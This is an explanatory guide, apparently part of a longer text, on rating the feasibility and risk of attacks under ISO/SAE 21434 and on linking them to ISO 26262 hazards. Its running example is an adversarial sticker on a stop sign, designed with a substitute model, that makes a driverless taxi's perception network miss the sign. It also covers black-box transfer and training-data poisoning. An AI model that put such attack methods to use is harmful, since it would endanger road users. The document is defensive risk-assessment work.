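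A manufacturer may use another method, because the three approaches are only recommendations. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025) warn in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* that "it was optional" is a weak argument for ignoring these recommendations, but they expect that the three approaches would hardly ever agree. Powley and colleagues studied the draft standard and found the methods neither equivalent nor interchangeable, according to the summary in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* by Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci.

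### The attack-potential approach

This approach comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard method for evaluating the security of IT products. The analyst chooses a level for each of five factors and adds up the points assigned to those levels. The same values from the standard appear in *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) and in Breier and Hou's work.

| Factor | Levels (points) |
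|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
| Specialist expertise | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

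More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge of the item is the information about the vehicle that the attacker needs, such as documents shared only between the maker and its supplier. The window of opportunity covers the kind of access and how long it lasts. For the similar EVITA scale, Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe specialised equipment as something the attacker lacks but can get without noticeable effort, and bespoke equipment as something that has to be made specially.

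### Scoring the sticker attack

The table scores the sticker for two attackers. One is an expert who has to develop the pattern with a substitute model and cannot test it on the taxi's network. The other is a layperson who prints a published pattern already shown to work on that network. The levels are illustrative, especially the expert's six months. Breier and Hou's reference values cover attacks on hardware, and they point out that deceiving a sensor needs a separate interpretation.

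| Factor | Expert who develops the pattern | Layperson who copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 6 months (17) | Up to 1 day (0) |
| Specialist expertise | Expert (6) | Layman (0) |
| Knowledge of the item | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Window of opportunity | Easy (1) | Easy (1) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Standard (0) |
| Total | 24 | 1 |
| Attack feasibility | Low | High |

The window of opportunity is rated "easy" rather than "unlimited" because the attacker has to put up the sticker unnoticed and it has to stay there until a taxi comes. A computer and a print shop count as standard equipment.

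The standard's example matrix, which Unger and colleagues reproduce in full, turns these ratings into risk values.

| Attack feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The collision with the cyclist has a severe impact, so the risk value is 3 for the expert and 5 for the layperson, even though the sticker, the sign and the injury are the same in both cases.

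The expert's score depends heavily on the estimate of time. If the work took four weeks instead of six months, the total would fall from 24 to 11, and the rating would rise from low to high. The step from one month to six months is worth 13 points, more than any other step on the scale. Two analysts who disagree about whether the job takes four weeks or five could therefore report risk values of 5 and 3.

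The rating also depends on which version of the scale a team uses. EVITA gives 10 points for up to six months, which would bring the expert's total to 17, a medium rating. Röttgermann and colleagues print a scale that gives only 4 points for six months, so the total would be 11, a high rating. They label that table I.7, but the published standard has only eight annexes and therefore no Annex I, so the values may come from a draft. A TARA should include the point table it used, since "attack potential according to ISO/SAE 21434" evidently doesn't identify a single scale.

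HEAVENS, another automotive risk method, leaves out elapsed time because its developers considered it secondary. Röttgermann and colleagues tested whether companies could use HEAVENS scores in place of the standard's attack-potential approach. They compared all 256 combinations of the other four factors and found that the two methods gave the same rating in 189 of them and differed by one level in the rest.

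However, they had no independent values for elapsed time, so they set it to half the sum of the other four factors. This would give the expert's sticker 3.5 points for elapsed time instead of 17. With their conversion, HEAVENS rates both the expert and the layperson as high. The ratings don't reflect the difference because the sticker needs little equipment and no secret information but may need a lot of time.

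### Who should count as the attacker?

The two scores differ only in time and expertise, and both can fall to zero as soon as somebody publishes a working pattern. Breier and Hou found the same effect in hardware attacks. One of their examples uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a control unit accept software it should reject. The first attacker, who has to work out where and when to apply the pulse, scores 27, or very low feasibility. A later attacker who owns the vehicle and has the published procedure scores 11, or high feasibility. A later attacker who has to remove the unit from somebody else's car and refit it unnoticed scores 21, or low feasibility.

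They recommend rating the follower unless evidence shows that an attacker has to repeat the development work for each unit. They argue that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which leaves plenty of time for attack procedures to spread. This argument fits the taxi because the whole fleet runs the same network.

The objection to a high rating is that a layperson needs a working published attack to copy. When Wang and colleagues tested published stop-sign attacks on commercial cars, the attacks worked in only two of 12 combinations. If no published pattern fools the taxi's network, the layperson cannot carry out the attack, and the high rating applies to an attack that does not yet exist.

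Breier and Hou also have a rule that a component gets no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does. The taxi's maker could test this by printing the published patterns and driving the taxi past them on a test track. Until then, it should use the layperson's score. If all the patterns fail, it can use the expert's score, cite the test report, and repeat the test when researchers publish a new pattern.

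Even then, the risk value may not fall to 3. The second attack path uses a salvaged camera unit, on which the expert can test each version of the sticker. If the unit shortens the work to a month but counts as specialised equipment, the total is 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 15, which gives medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. If the team follows the standard's example and gives the threat scenario the highest rating among its paths, this path determines the scenario's rating.

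Smart card evaluators score developing an attack separately from repeating it, so they don't have to choose between the two attackers. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction, but a team can still record both totals. From "24 to develop, 1 to copy", a reviewer can see how much easier the attack would become if someone published it.

None of the five factors directly measures how often the attack works. Breier and Hou count poor repeatability as extra time, since the attacker has to keep trying. But a sticker left on a sign can work on any passing vehicle without further effort from the attacker. If it fools a taxi on 2% of approaches and taxis pass the sign 50 times a day, the chance of at least one missed sign in a day is about 64%, assuming the approaches are independent. A low success rate per approach might therefore add only a few days to the attack, and one point to its score.

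### Combining the steps of a path

The sticker's path has seven steps, and the scores above treat them as one job. Teams that rate each step separately need a rule for combining the results, and published examples differ:

- Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, take the most demanding level of each factor found anywhere on the path.
- Unger and colleagues add up the points of all the steps that have to succeed.
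- EVITA, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it, rates each step and gives the path the lowest feasibility among them.

Suppose a team lists the training of the substitute model as a separate step that takes a proficient person up to a week, which is worth 4 points. Under the rule of Dantas and colleagues, the expert's total stays at 24. Under EVITA's rule, the path's feasibility also stays low, because designing the pattern is still the hardest step. Adding the points gives a total of 28, which lowers the feasibility to very low and the risk value to 2, although the attacker's work is unchanged.

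Adding across the steps of an attack makes sense for time if the team sums the days and then converts the total to points. It makes less sense for expertise, because an expert who can design the adversarial pattern can also train the substitute model. ATLAS divides attacks into fine steps, so a team that copies its techniques into an attack tree and adds the points will tend to rate the attacks as less feasible than they are.

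### The CVSS approach

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a widely used method for scoring flaws in software. Annex G takes over only its formula for exploitability:

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

*V* is the attack vector, which can be network, adjacent, local or physical. *C* is the complexity of the attack, *P* is the access rights the attacker needs beforehand, and *U* is whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Each level of these variables has a fixed numerical value, and a higher *E* means an easier attack. An *E* of 1.05 or less gives a very low feasibility rating.

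For a physical vector, *V* is 0.20. The sticker attack needs no access rights and no help from a user, so *P* and *U* both have their highest value, 0.85. The expert's attack has high complexity (0.44) and scores 0.52, while the layperson's has low complexity (0.77) and scores 0.91. Both scores correspond to a very low feasibility rating.

Breier and Hou point out that an attack with a physical vector can score at most 0.91. Once an analyst chooses that vector, the other three inputs therefore cannot change the rating.

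### The attack-vector approach

The third approach uses the attack vector alone. A network attack has high feasibility, an adjacent one medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. The idea is that an attack is more feasible the farther away the attacker can be, both logically and physically.

This is reasonable for a computer in a locked server room, where an attacker has to enter the room to gain physical access. An attacker targeting the taxi has to walk up to a road sign at some point, but never needs to open, touch or see the vehicle. An analyst who reads "physical adversarial attack" and picks the physical vector gives the sticker very low feasibility and a risk value of 2, regardless of who made the pattern.

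Another analyst might argue that the attacker acts on the taxi from nearby, through its camera, and choose the adjacent vector. Feasibility would then be medium and the risk value 4. Under the CVSS approach, the same choice would raise the expert's result from 0.52 to about 1.62 and the layperson's from 0.91 to about 2.84, both well above the limit for a "very low" rating. None of the four categories properly describes a changed object in a camera's field of view, so a team needs to choose one and record why.

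| Approach | Expert who develops the pattern | Layperson who copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | Low, risk value 3 | High, risk value 5 |
| CVSS with physical vector | Very low, risk value 2 | Very low, risk value 2 |
| Attack vector, physical | Very low, risk value 2 | Very low, risk value 2 |
| Attack vector, adjacent | Medium, risk value 4 | Medium, risk value 4 |

The difference between 2 and 3 matters because, in Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly reduce risks from a value of 3 upwards. A manufacturer with that threshold would derive no requirement from a sticker attack rated 2. The standard's example for cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how rigorous the security work has to be, has the same bias. For a severe impact, a physical attack vector leads to level 2 of 4, the lowest level for that impact.

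In *PSP Framework*, Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) criticise the attack-vector table for a similar reason. They work on engine and powertrain electronics, where physical attacks are neither rare nor complex, because owners who want more power or fewer emission controls have unlimited time with their own cars. They therefore adjust the ratings according to how much attention an attack gets on social media. They search Twitter for hashtags such as #dpfdelete, which refers to removing a diesel particulate filter, and count views and interactions.

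Oberti and colleagues correct the ratings only for attacks that the owner knows about and approves. They keep the standard's table for attacks by outsiders, so a sticker that a stranger puts on a sign would still get a very low feasibility rating. Their result for engine reprogramming also depended on the period their posts covered. When they used only recent posts, attacks through the diagnostic port overtook physical ones.

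Of the three approaches, attack potential suits the sticker best because it scores the attacker's time and expertise directly. When somebody publishes a working pattern, the attack-vector rating does not change, and the CVSS rating stays very low if the analyst has chosen the physical vector. Breier and Hou cite two criticisms of attack potential. Greiner and colleagues report that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving, concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort, which is a good reason to keep the five factor levels in the TARA alongside the total.

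### The UC Irvine ranking of physical attacks

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), from the University of California, Irvine, was an early attempt to compare physical attacks with one another. Chakraborty and Chen surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against vehicle perception and sorted the attacks into eight types to learn which ones people would actually use. A laser attack, for example, may work well in the laboratory but require some $10,000 of bulky equipment that any passer-by would notice.

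Each type of attack was scored on how easy it is to deploy, how hard it is to notice and how little it costs. On each criterion, the level most favourable to the attacker is worth 1, the middle level 2/3 and the least favourable 1/3. The score is the product of the three values.

| Attack type | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Low cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image, such as a poster of a person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
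| Patch, such as a sticker on a sign | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Light projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Acoustic signal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The taxi's sticker is a patch, and it ranks below the printed image only because its noise-like pattern looks suspicious, while a poster could pass for an advertisement. The attack-vector approach could give the sticker and the laser the same rating, but here the sticker scores 18 times as high as the laser.

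The ranking has serious gaps because it uses only three of the seven metrics Chakraborty and Chen identified. It leaves out the attacker's knowledge of the system, the attack's effectiveness, its robustness to weather and lighting, and whether researchers tested it on a component, in a simulation or on a whole vehicle. Without effectiveness, a patch that never fools any car would still score 0.67. If effectiveness were included, and the patch got 1/3 for it while the 3D object got 1, the patch would fall to 0.22, below the 3D object's 0.33.

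The two researchers also assigned the values by their own judgement, which they call subjective, and say a user study is needed to obtain real ones. They describe the score as a likelihood and justify multiplying the metrics by treating them as independent. Independence is not enough to make the product a probability, and a score of 1 for printed images does not mean that someone is certain to use them. The order of the attack types is more informative than their scores.

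The score also can't replace a feasibility rating in the risk matrix. It covers stealth, which is not one of the five Annex G factors, and it combines time, materials and expertise into one three-level grade for deployment. A patch gets the top grade because it is easy to put up, so the score does not distinguish the expert who designs the pattern from the layperson who copies it. An analyst can still use the reasons given for the score. For instance, the note that a patch looks suspicious is relevant to how long the sticker would stay on the sign, which affects the window of opportunity.

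### Can ATLAS maturity serve as a feasibility rating?

Teams could convert the three maturity levels in ATLAS directly into feasibility ratings, with realised as high, demonstrated as medium and feasible as low. This would save a lot of work and make different teams' ratings agree.

However, maturity measures the evidence that a technique has been used, not the effort an attack requires, which is what feasibility measures. A single successful attack would raise a technique's maturity to "realised" whether a well-funded group spent a year on it or a layperson did it with a printer. A trivially easy attack that nobody has reported outside a research paper stays at "feasible".

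On the taxi's attack path, Black-Box Transfer, Physical Countermeasures and Physical Environment Access are classed as demonstrated, and Evade AI Model as realised. If the path takes the lowest level among these steps, the conversion gives medium feasibility for both the expert and the layperson. The rating would stay at medium even if somebody published a pattern that worked on this exact taxi, because another demonstration doesn't change the level of a technique that is already demonstrated. Under the attack-potential approach, the same publication would raise the rating from low to high.

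The level could also rise for reasons unrelated to vehicles. If a criminal used a transferred pattern against an identity check, MITRE could raise Black-Box Transfer to "realised", even though the taxi's camera would be no easier to fool.

The field is still relevant to feasibility, because a real incident often means that others can copy a procedure, a tool or a working example. Breier and Hou's method for handling published hardware attacks would suit this field. In their method, a known attack on a similar component can raise the standard of proof but does not set the feasibility rating. Under the higher standard, the maker has to test the component's resistance where a supplier's summary would otherwise have been enough. The known attack also counts as evidence that attackers can reach the component, but only if the access used in that attack matches what an attacker on this vehicle would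 have.

An analyst could treat a change of maturity level in the same way. If the level of Black-Box Transfer changed to "realised", the analyst would read the new case study to check whether the attackers had released their pattern or code, and whether their camera and viewing conditions resembled the taxi's. If a layperson could now repeat the attack on a street sign, the levels for time and expertise would change, and so would the risk value.

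## How is a threat scenario tied to an ISO 26262 hazard?

A TARA and a HARA can describe the same collision with different causes. In the taxi's TARA, someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, and the taxi drives into the junction and hits a cyclist. In its HARA, a memory error deletes the stop sign from the list of detected signs, and the taxi hits the same cyclist. An analyst links the damage scenario in the TARA to the hazardous event in the HARA that ends in the same harm. The two teams can then share the description of the driving situation and the injury rating, but not an overall grade, because an ASIL and a cybersecurity risk value depend on different factors.

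### From damage scenario to hazardous event

The table sets the two records for the illustrative taxi side by side.

| | HARA | TARA |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Automated driving function | Automated driving function |
| Vehicle behaviour | Hazard: the vehicle fails to stop where it must | First part of the damage scenario: the taxi enters a junction without stopping |
| Driving situation | City junction, cyclist crossing | City junction, cyclist crossing |
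| Harm | Severity S3 | Safety impact severe |
| Cause | Electronic fault, such as a memory error | Deliberate act, such as a sticker on the sign |
| Other factors in the rating | Exposure and controllability | Attack feasibility |
| Result | ASIL D | Risk value 3 (expert attacker) or 5 (layperson with a working published pattern) |
| Top-level requirement | Safety goal | Cybersecurity goal |

To link a threat scenario to a hazard, the analyst identifies the vehicle's behaviour in the damage scenario and looks for that behaviour among the hazards in the HARA. The analyst then finds the hazardous event with the matching driving situation and writes its identifier into the TARA record. If the HARA team rates the injury S2 and the TARA team assumes a death, either one team has made a mistake or the two assumed different driving situations.

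Several threat scenarios can map to one hazardous event, as the sticker and the forged message do. Some damage scenarios have no counterpart in the HARA. For example, a leak of camera images that show passers-by harms privacy but injures nobody.

If a damage scenario with injuries has no corresponding ISO 26262 hazard, the safety engineers may have overlooked one, or the harm may be one that only an attacker is likely to cause. An intruder in the taxi's network could suppress the stop and switch off the headlights at the same time, which would otherwise take two unrelated faults.

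The link works only if both teams draw the item's boundary in the same place, but the two standards define an item slightly differently. In ISO 26262, an item implements a vehicle-level function or part of one. ISO/SAE 21434 adapted this definition and dropped "or part of a function", so a system that implements only part of a vehicle-level function is a component. The taxi's automated driving function is an item under both definitions, but its camera network alone could be an item only under ISO 26262.

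### What the standards require teams to exchange

Under requirement RQ-05-05 of ISO/SAE 21434, an organisation must identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and maintain communication channels between them. Functional safety is one of the disciplines it names. The standard's examples of information to exchange are threat scenarios and hazards, cybersecurity goals and safety goals, and security requirements that conflict with safety requirements. The taxi's requirements would conflict in this way if the security engineers wanted it to brake hard whenever a sign looked manipulated, since a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision.

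Only the communication channels are mandatory, and the list of what to exchange through them is an example, so a manufacturer could comply without linking any damage scenario to a hazardous event.

The safety standard is similarly loose. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018) lists references to cybersecurity among the main changes from the 2011 edition. It also calls for a safety culture that promotes "effective communication with other disciplines related to functional safety". According to the training company Tonex, organisations must create and maintain communication channels between functional safety and cybersecurity. Annex E offers guidance on how the two disciplines may interact, but it is informative, so organisations don't have to follow it.

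The severity classes provide a firmer connection. ISO 26262-3, which contains the HARA, is the only normative reference in ISO/SAE 21434, or outside document whose content forms part of its requirements. The reference specifies the second edition, from 2018, so only that edition applies. When ISO publishes the third edition of ISO 26262, TARAs will formally still depend on the second until a revised ISO/SAE 21434 appears, which Krzeszewski expects in 2029 at the earliest. If the third edition changed the severity classes, a manufacturer might have to grade the same collision on two scales.

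### The same injury, different ratings

The TARA's safety impact rating follows the HARA's severity classes. S0 corresponds to negligible impact, S1 to moderate, S2 to major and S3 to severe. Exposure and controllability have no such counterpart. ISO/SAE defines impact as an "estimate of magnitude of damage or physical harm".

The next table shows the effect in three cases. The risk values are again for the expert and the layperson.

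| Case | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL | Safety impact | Risk value (expert / layperson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi at a city junction, nobody aboard can intervene | S3 | E4 | C3 | D | Severe | 3 / 5 |
| Car at the same junction, attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | C | Severe | 3 / 5 |
| Taxi at a railway crossing it uses a few times a year | S3 | E2 | C3 | B | Severe | 3 / 5 |

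An attentive driver lowers the ASIL from D to C but leaves the impact rating at severe, because the cyclist's injuries in a collision do not depend on who was responsible for watching the road.

An analyst may object that an attentive driver makes a collision less likely and that the TARA should reflect this, as the older EVITA method does. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a team could record its reliance on the driver as an assumption and use that assumption to justify retaining part of the risk. The safety engineers can supply evidence for it, because ISO 26262 requires them to validate their assumptions about how people respond.

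That evidence may not apply to every attack. A HARA typically assesses how a driver copes with a particular malfunction while the rest of the car works. An intruder in the car's network could disable both the stop function and the warning that would alert the driver. A sticker on a sign doesn't affect the warnings, so the controllability class is easier to justify for the sticker than for the intrusion.

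### Exposure when someone chooses the situation

In a HARA, a rare driving situation lowers the ASIL because a random fault would coincide with it only by chance. Suppose the maker treats failing to stop at a railway crossing as a separate hazard, and its taxis use such crossings only a few times a year. An electronic fault could cause a collision with a train only if it were present during one of those crossings, so the hazard is rated ASIL B.

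An attacker can make an attack coincide with a rare driving situation, for example by putting a sticker on the stop sign at a railway crossing and ordering a taxi to an address on the other side. If the TARA included exposure as a factor, the crossing would appear less risky than a city junction, even though the attacker can choose either.

An attacker cannot control whether a cyclist or a train is there at the right moment, and a prankster may simply pick the nearest sign. Traffic data from the HARA can therefore help the analyst judge how often a sticker at a given junction would lead to a collision. However, the data describe only the traffic, so the analyst should not use them to lower the impact rating of a collision that an attacker can wait for.

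### Why an ASIL does not grade resistance to attack

An ASIL determines how rigorously developers must guard against systematic failures, such as software bugs, and random hardware failures. In many of its tables, ISO 26262 highly recommends a method for a given ASIL, recommends it, or makes no recommendation for or against it. Following the methods for ASIL D makes it less likely that a bug or a failing memory cell will delete the stop sign from the taxi's list. But if the sticker makes the network give a wrong output, the computer will pass it on as reliably as a correct one.

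Some safety measures look like security measures but protect only against accidental faults. For example, a simple checksum can detect accidental corruption of a message on the vehicle's internal network, but an attacker who knows how to calculate the checksum can attach a valid one to a forged message.

For the same collision, the taxi's stop function could be rated ASIL D, the highest safety grade, but only level 2 of 4 in ISO/SAE 21434's example of cybersecurity assurance levels. A team that treated ASIL D as proof of strong protection would miss this difference.

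### Redundancy and a single attacker

Engineers often use redundancy to meet a demanding ASIL. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) covers decomposition, in which they split a safety requirement between redundant elements that can each have a lower ASIL. For example, two sufficiently independent ASIL B elements can together meet an ASIL D requirement. It also covers the analysis of dependent failures, in which engineers look for causes that could disable both elements, such as a shared power supply.

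Suppose the taxi has two camera networks, and each misses one stop sign in 1,000 for unrelated reasons. Both will then miss the same sign only once in a million approaches. This calculation fails for the sticker because it is in view of both cameras and could cause both networks to miss the sign.

In transfer tests by Wang and colleagues in 2024, stickers computed for one detector fooled six other detectors 39.1% of the time on average. If the taxi's second network behaved like those detectors, it would miss the altered sign on about 39% of approaches instead of the 0.1% in the calculation. The second network would still help, but far less than calculated in the safety argument. An attacker who knew about both networks could also design a pattern to fool the pair. The tests used research detectors one at a time, so the figure for a redundant production system could be higher or lower.

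Redundancy should be more effective when the second source of information is of a different kind. A map that records stop signs is unaffected by a sticker, so the attacker would also have to alter the map. For the two-camera design, the security team can report the sticker to the safety engineers as a shared cause to consider in their analysis of dependent failures.

### The joint workflow of Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner

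Pavlitska and colleagues carried out a HARA and a TARA side by side on a camera perception system in a vehicle of at least Level 3. They organised both analyses around five limitations of neural networks, because they found that existing standards cover them unevenly. Of the nine standards and laws they compared, ISO 26262 covers none of the five and ISO/SAE 21434 covers only robustness. UL 4600, an American safety standard for automated vehicles, covers all five.

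The workflow has six steps:

1. Both analyses start from the same item, a perception module that takes in camera images and sends the planner a list of objects or a labelled image.
2. The HARA examines how each limitation could degrade the module's function. The TARA lists assets, security properties and security goals.
3. The HARA identifies hazards, and the TARA identifies threat scenarios.
4. The HARA rates severity, exposure and controllability, and the TARA rates impact and feasibility.
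5. These ratings lead to an ASIL in the HARA and a risk level in the TARA.
6. The HARA ends with safety goals and the TARA with decisions on how to treat each risk.

The main results are as follows, with the risk levels in the order of the threat scenarios.

| Limitation | Hazard in the HARA | Threat scenarios in the TARA | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The system misses objects in unfamiliar conditions, and a collision follows | An unseen object makes the model fail; a shift in the data causes missed detections | High; high |
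| Poor efficiency | Late perception prevents timely braking or steering | Rapid scene changes slow perception; late outputs affect planning | Medium; low |
| Poor explainability | Developers cannot validate or debug the model, which hides failures | An attacker causes misclassifications that are hard to trace | Medium |
| Poor plausibility | Implausible outputs, such as false obstacles, trigger wrong manoeuvres | An attacker adds an object that makes no sense in the scene | Medium |
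| Poor robustness | Crafted inputs cause misclassification and then a crash or missed detection | A crafted object corrupts the sensor data; manipulated images poison the training data; a sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | High; high; high |

Lack of robustness is the limitation most relevant to the taxi. In the HARA, the associated hazard has controllability C3 because a vehicle at Level 4 or above cannot fall back on a driver. The safety goal is to keep the perception models robust against adversarial manipulation of the sensor inputs or the surroundings. In the TARA, the crafted object and the sticker have medium feasibility because the attacker needs physical access or proximity. Poisoning has high feasibility because the team considers manipulated images easy to inject.

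Pavlitska and colleagues would reduce all three risks. They propose robust training and attack detection for the crafted object, and dataset integrity monitoring for poisoning. For the sticker, they propose physical robustness and adversarial training, which means training the network on manipulated inputs. They argue that robustness links safety and security especially closely.

### How well the workflow holds up

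Pavlitska and colleagues assigned all the ratings themselves and call the process inherently subjective. They used neither incident data nor a panel of experts, and suggest both for future work. They give only a short reason for each rating, which makes the ratings hard for another team to check.

The paper's reasons for its feasibility ratings also do not follow any of the standard's three example approaches. "Needs physical proximity" concerns the attack vector, but the attack-vector approach rates the feasibility of a physical attack as very low, whereas the paper rates the sticker as medium. The paper also labels all three robustness threats "high", but if all three can kill someone, the standard's example matrix gives the object and the sticker a risk value of 4 and the poisoning a value of 5.

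More fundamentally, the HARA's robustness row includes an attack in the hazard, although a HARA covers only malfunctioning behaviour. An analyst who sees a row about crafted inputs might also misuse the exposure class to rate the likelihood of an attack. The same attack also appears in the TARA, so two teams could rate it incompatibly.

For the taxi, the hazard should be "the vehicle fails to stop where it must", without naming a cause. Its ASIL D rating comes from the possibility of an electronic fault. The sticker attack belongs in the TARA, with a reference to the hazardous event. The network's sensitivity to stickers exists without any fault, so it should be considered separately in the SOTIF analysis.

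The TARA has the opposite problem, because some of its threats no longer involve an attacker. In the paper's list of threat scenarios, one attacker deliberately presents unfamiliar data and another delays the module's outputs. The risk table lists these as "data shift leads to detection failure" and "output latency affects planning", which can both happen by accident. The paper rates the feasibility of the first as medium because such input is rare, although feasibility measures effort, not frequency. It justifies the second rating by calling latency an "internal issue", which suggests a performance problem more than an attack.

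The controllability ratings are based on different vehicles. The plausibility hazard is rated C2 because a driver may be able to regain control, while the robustness hazard is rated C3 because a Level 4 vehicle has no driver. An analyst who copied both ratings into the taxi's HARA would underrate the plausibility hazard, since nobody aboard can intervene. With severity and exposure unchanged, correcting C2 to C3 would normally raise the ASIL by one level.

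The perception module is an item only under the ISO 26262 definition, so using it as the shared item creates a mismatch. A maker could avoid this by treating the whole driving function as the item and listing the module's outputs as an asset.

The workflow is most useful for finding related entries. An analyst who has written down "late perception prevents timely braking" is likely to ask next whether an attacker could cause the delay. But the workflow has no rule for carrying a rating from one analysis to the other, such as deriving the safety impact from the severity class. The analyst would have to add one to keep the two analyses from rating the same injury differently.

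### SAHARA and the Bosch method

Earlier joint methods do specify what one analysis passes to the other. The timeline in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) includes SAHARA (Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis), which Macher and colleagues published in 2015, six years before ISO/SAE 21434.

According to *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017), a survey of seven joint methods, a team using SAHARA first carries out an ordinary HARA with ASILs and safety goals. It then uses STRIDE to look for attacks, and scores each threat for its criticality and for the resources and know-how the attacker needs. These three scores give a security level. Threats with a criticality above 2 may violate a safety goal, so the team passes them on for further safety analysis.

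Whether a threat is passed to the safety engineers depends only on its criticality. For the taxi, they would hear about the sticker whether the attacker was an expert or a layperson, since a missed stop sign can kill someone in either case. This filter is sensible because the feasibility of an attack can change as soon as someone publishes a working pattern. The security level is less informative for the sticker because it has no factor for time, which accounts for most of the expert's effort.

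*strideSEA* (2025), which presents another STRIDE-based method, criticises SAHARA's impact analysis for being qualitative and not leading to recommended security controls. For the taxi, safety engineers would learn from SAHARA that the sticker threatens a safety goal, but they would have to look elsewhere for countermeasures, for example in the mitigations in ATLAS.

*Safety goals in vehicle security analyses* (Förster, Loderhose and colleagues, 2019) describes a method by Bosch engineers that works in the other direction, taking the safety goals from the HARA and adding them to the TARA as security goals. The method then uses attack potential to rate how feasible it is for an attacker to violate each goal. The risk measure also uses the severity and controllability ratings that safety experts have already assigned. The paper demonstrates the method on an automatic emergency braking system.

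For the taxi, the analyst would enter the goal "The vehicle shall not enter a junction without stopping where a stop is required" directly into the TARA and look for ways to violate it, such as the sticker or a forged message. Förster and colleagues base their risk measure on severity and controllability but not exposure, which is appropriate when an attacker can choose the situation. Unlike the impact rating in ISO/SAE 21434, their measure takes account of the driver, so the car with an attentive driver and the driverless taxi can receive different risk ratings.

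The Bosch method depends on a good HARA, because any safety goal missing from the HARA will also be missing from the TARA's input. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) uses the same order in an automated tool, with the safety analysis first. A maker can reduce this dependence by passing results in both directions. The HARA supplies safety goals and severity classes to the TARA, and the TARA returns any threat that could violate a safety goal or that reveals an unlisted hazard.

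It is hard to tell which method works best in practice. Czekster notes that organisations and researchers are reluctant to share their threat models, mainly because doing so could expose weaknesses to attackers or competitors.

### Combining hazards and threats in one score

Piatek's (2025) doctoral thesis proposes a Weighted Safety Score that rates hazards and threats on a common scale, with weights for different automotive domains. A single score could help a manager compare projects, but it depends on the weights, and the manager cannot tell from a change in the score whether a fault or an attack has become more serious.

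*Navigating Security and Safety Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Rahim, Ali and Barabady, 2025) rates attacks, sensor failures and unusual driving situations in one table of likelihood and impact. It rates adversarial attacks on camera inputs as high likelihood and critical impact, requiring immediate action. It rates camera failure in low light as medium likelihood and high impact, and makes it a high priority. It bases the likelihoods on reported incidents, theory and experiments, so the same column covers both how often a sensor fails in bad weather and how easily researchers can fool a camera.

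In all 18 rows, the priority depends only on the impact, not on the likelihood. Critical impact leads to immediate action, high impact to high priority and medium impact to medium priority. A fallen tree on a motorway therefore gets the same priority as an attack on the camera, although the tree's likelihood is low and the attack's is high. Under this table, the taxi's sticker would keep its priority even if the maker had shown on a test track that no published pattern could fool its network.

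## When is a weakness that attackers can exploit also a SOTIF matter?

A weakness that attackers can exploit is also a SOTIF matter if ordinary road conditions can trigger it. ISO 21448 excludes attacks, so a sticker optimised to hide a stop sign from the taxi's network belongs in the TARA. But mud or graffiti might hide the sign from the same network, and that would reveal a functional insufficiency. The safety and security teams can therefore both be responsible for the same weakness, and each may assume the other is dealing with it.

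### What ISO 21448 includes and excludes

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Its scope clause excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, cybersecurity threats, and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse.

Misuse means using the vehicle in a way the manufacturer did not intend. In one example from ISO (2022), a driver switches on a motorway function in a city, and the car does not react to a stop sign. This misuse can set off the hazardous behaviour, so it counts as a potential triggering condition. Falling asleep while a Level 2 system needs supervision is also misuse, but it only makes the outcome worse. The definition excludes deliberate alterations to the system and any use intended to cause harm.

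The standard's introduction also assigns the causes of hazardous events to particular standards. Four of the entries could apply to a stop sign.

| Cause of the hazardous event | Standard |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 |
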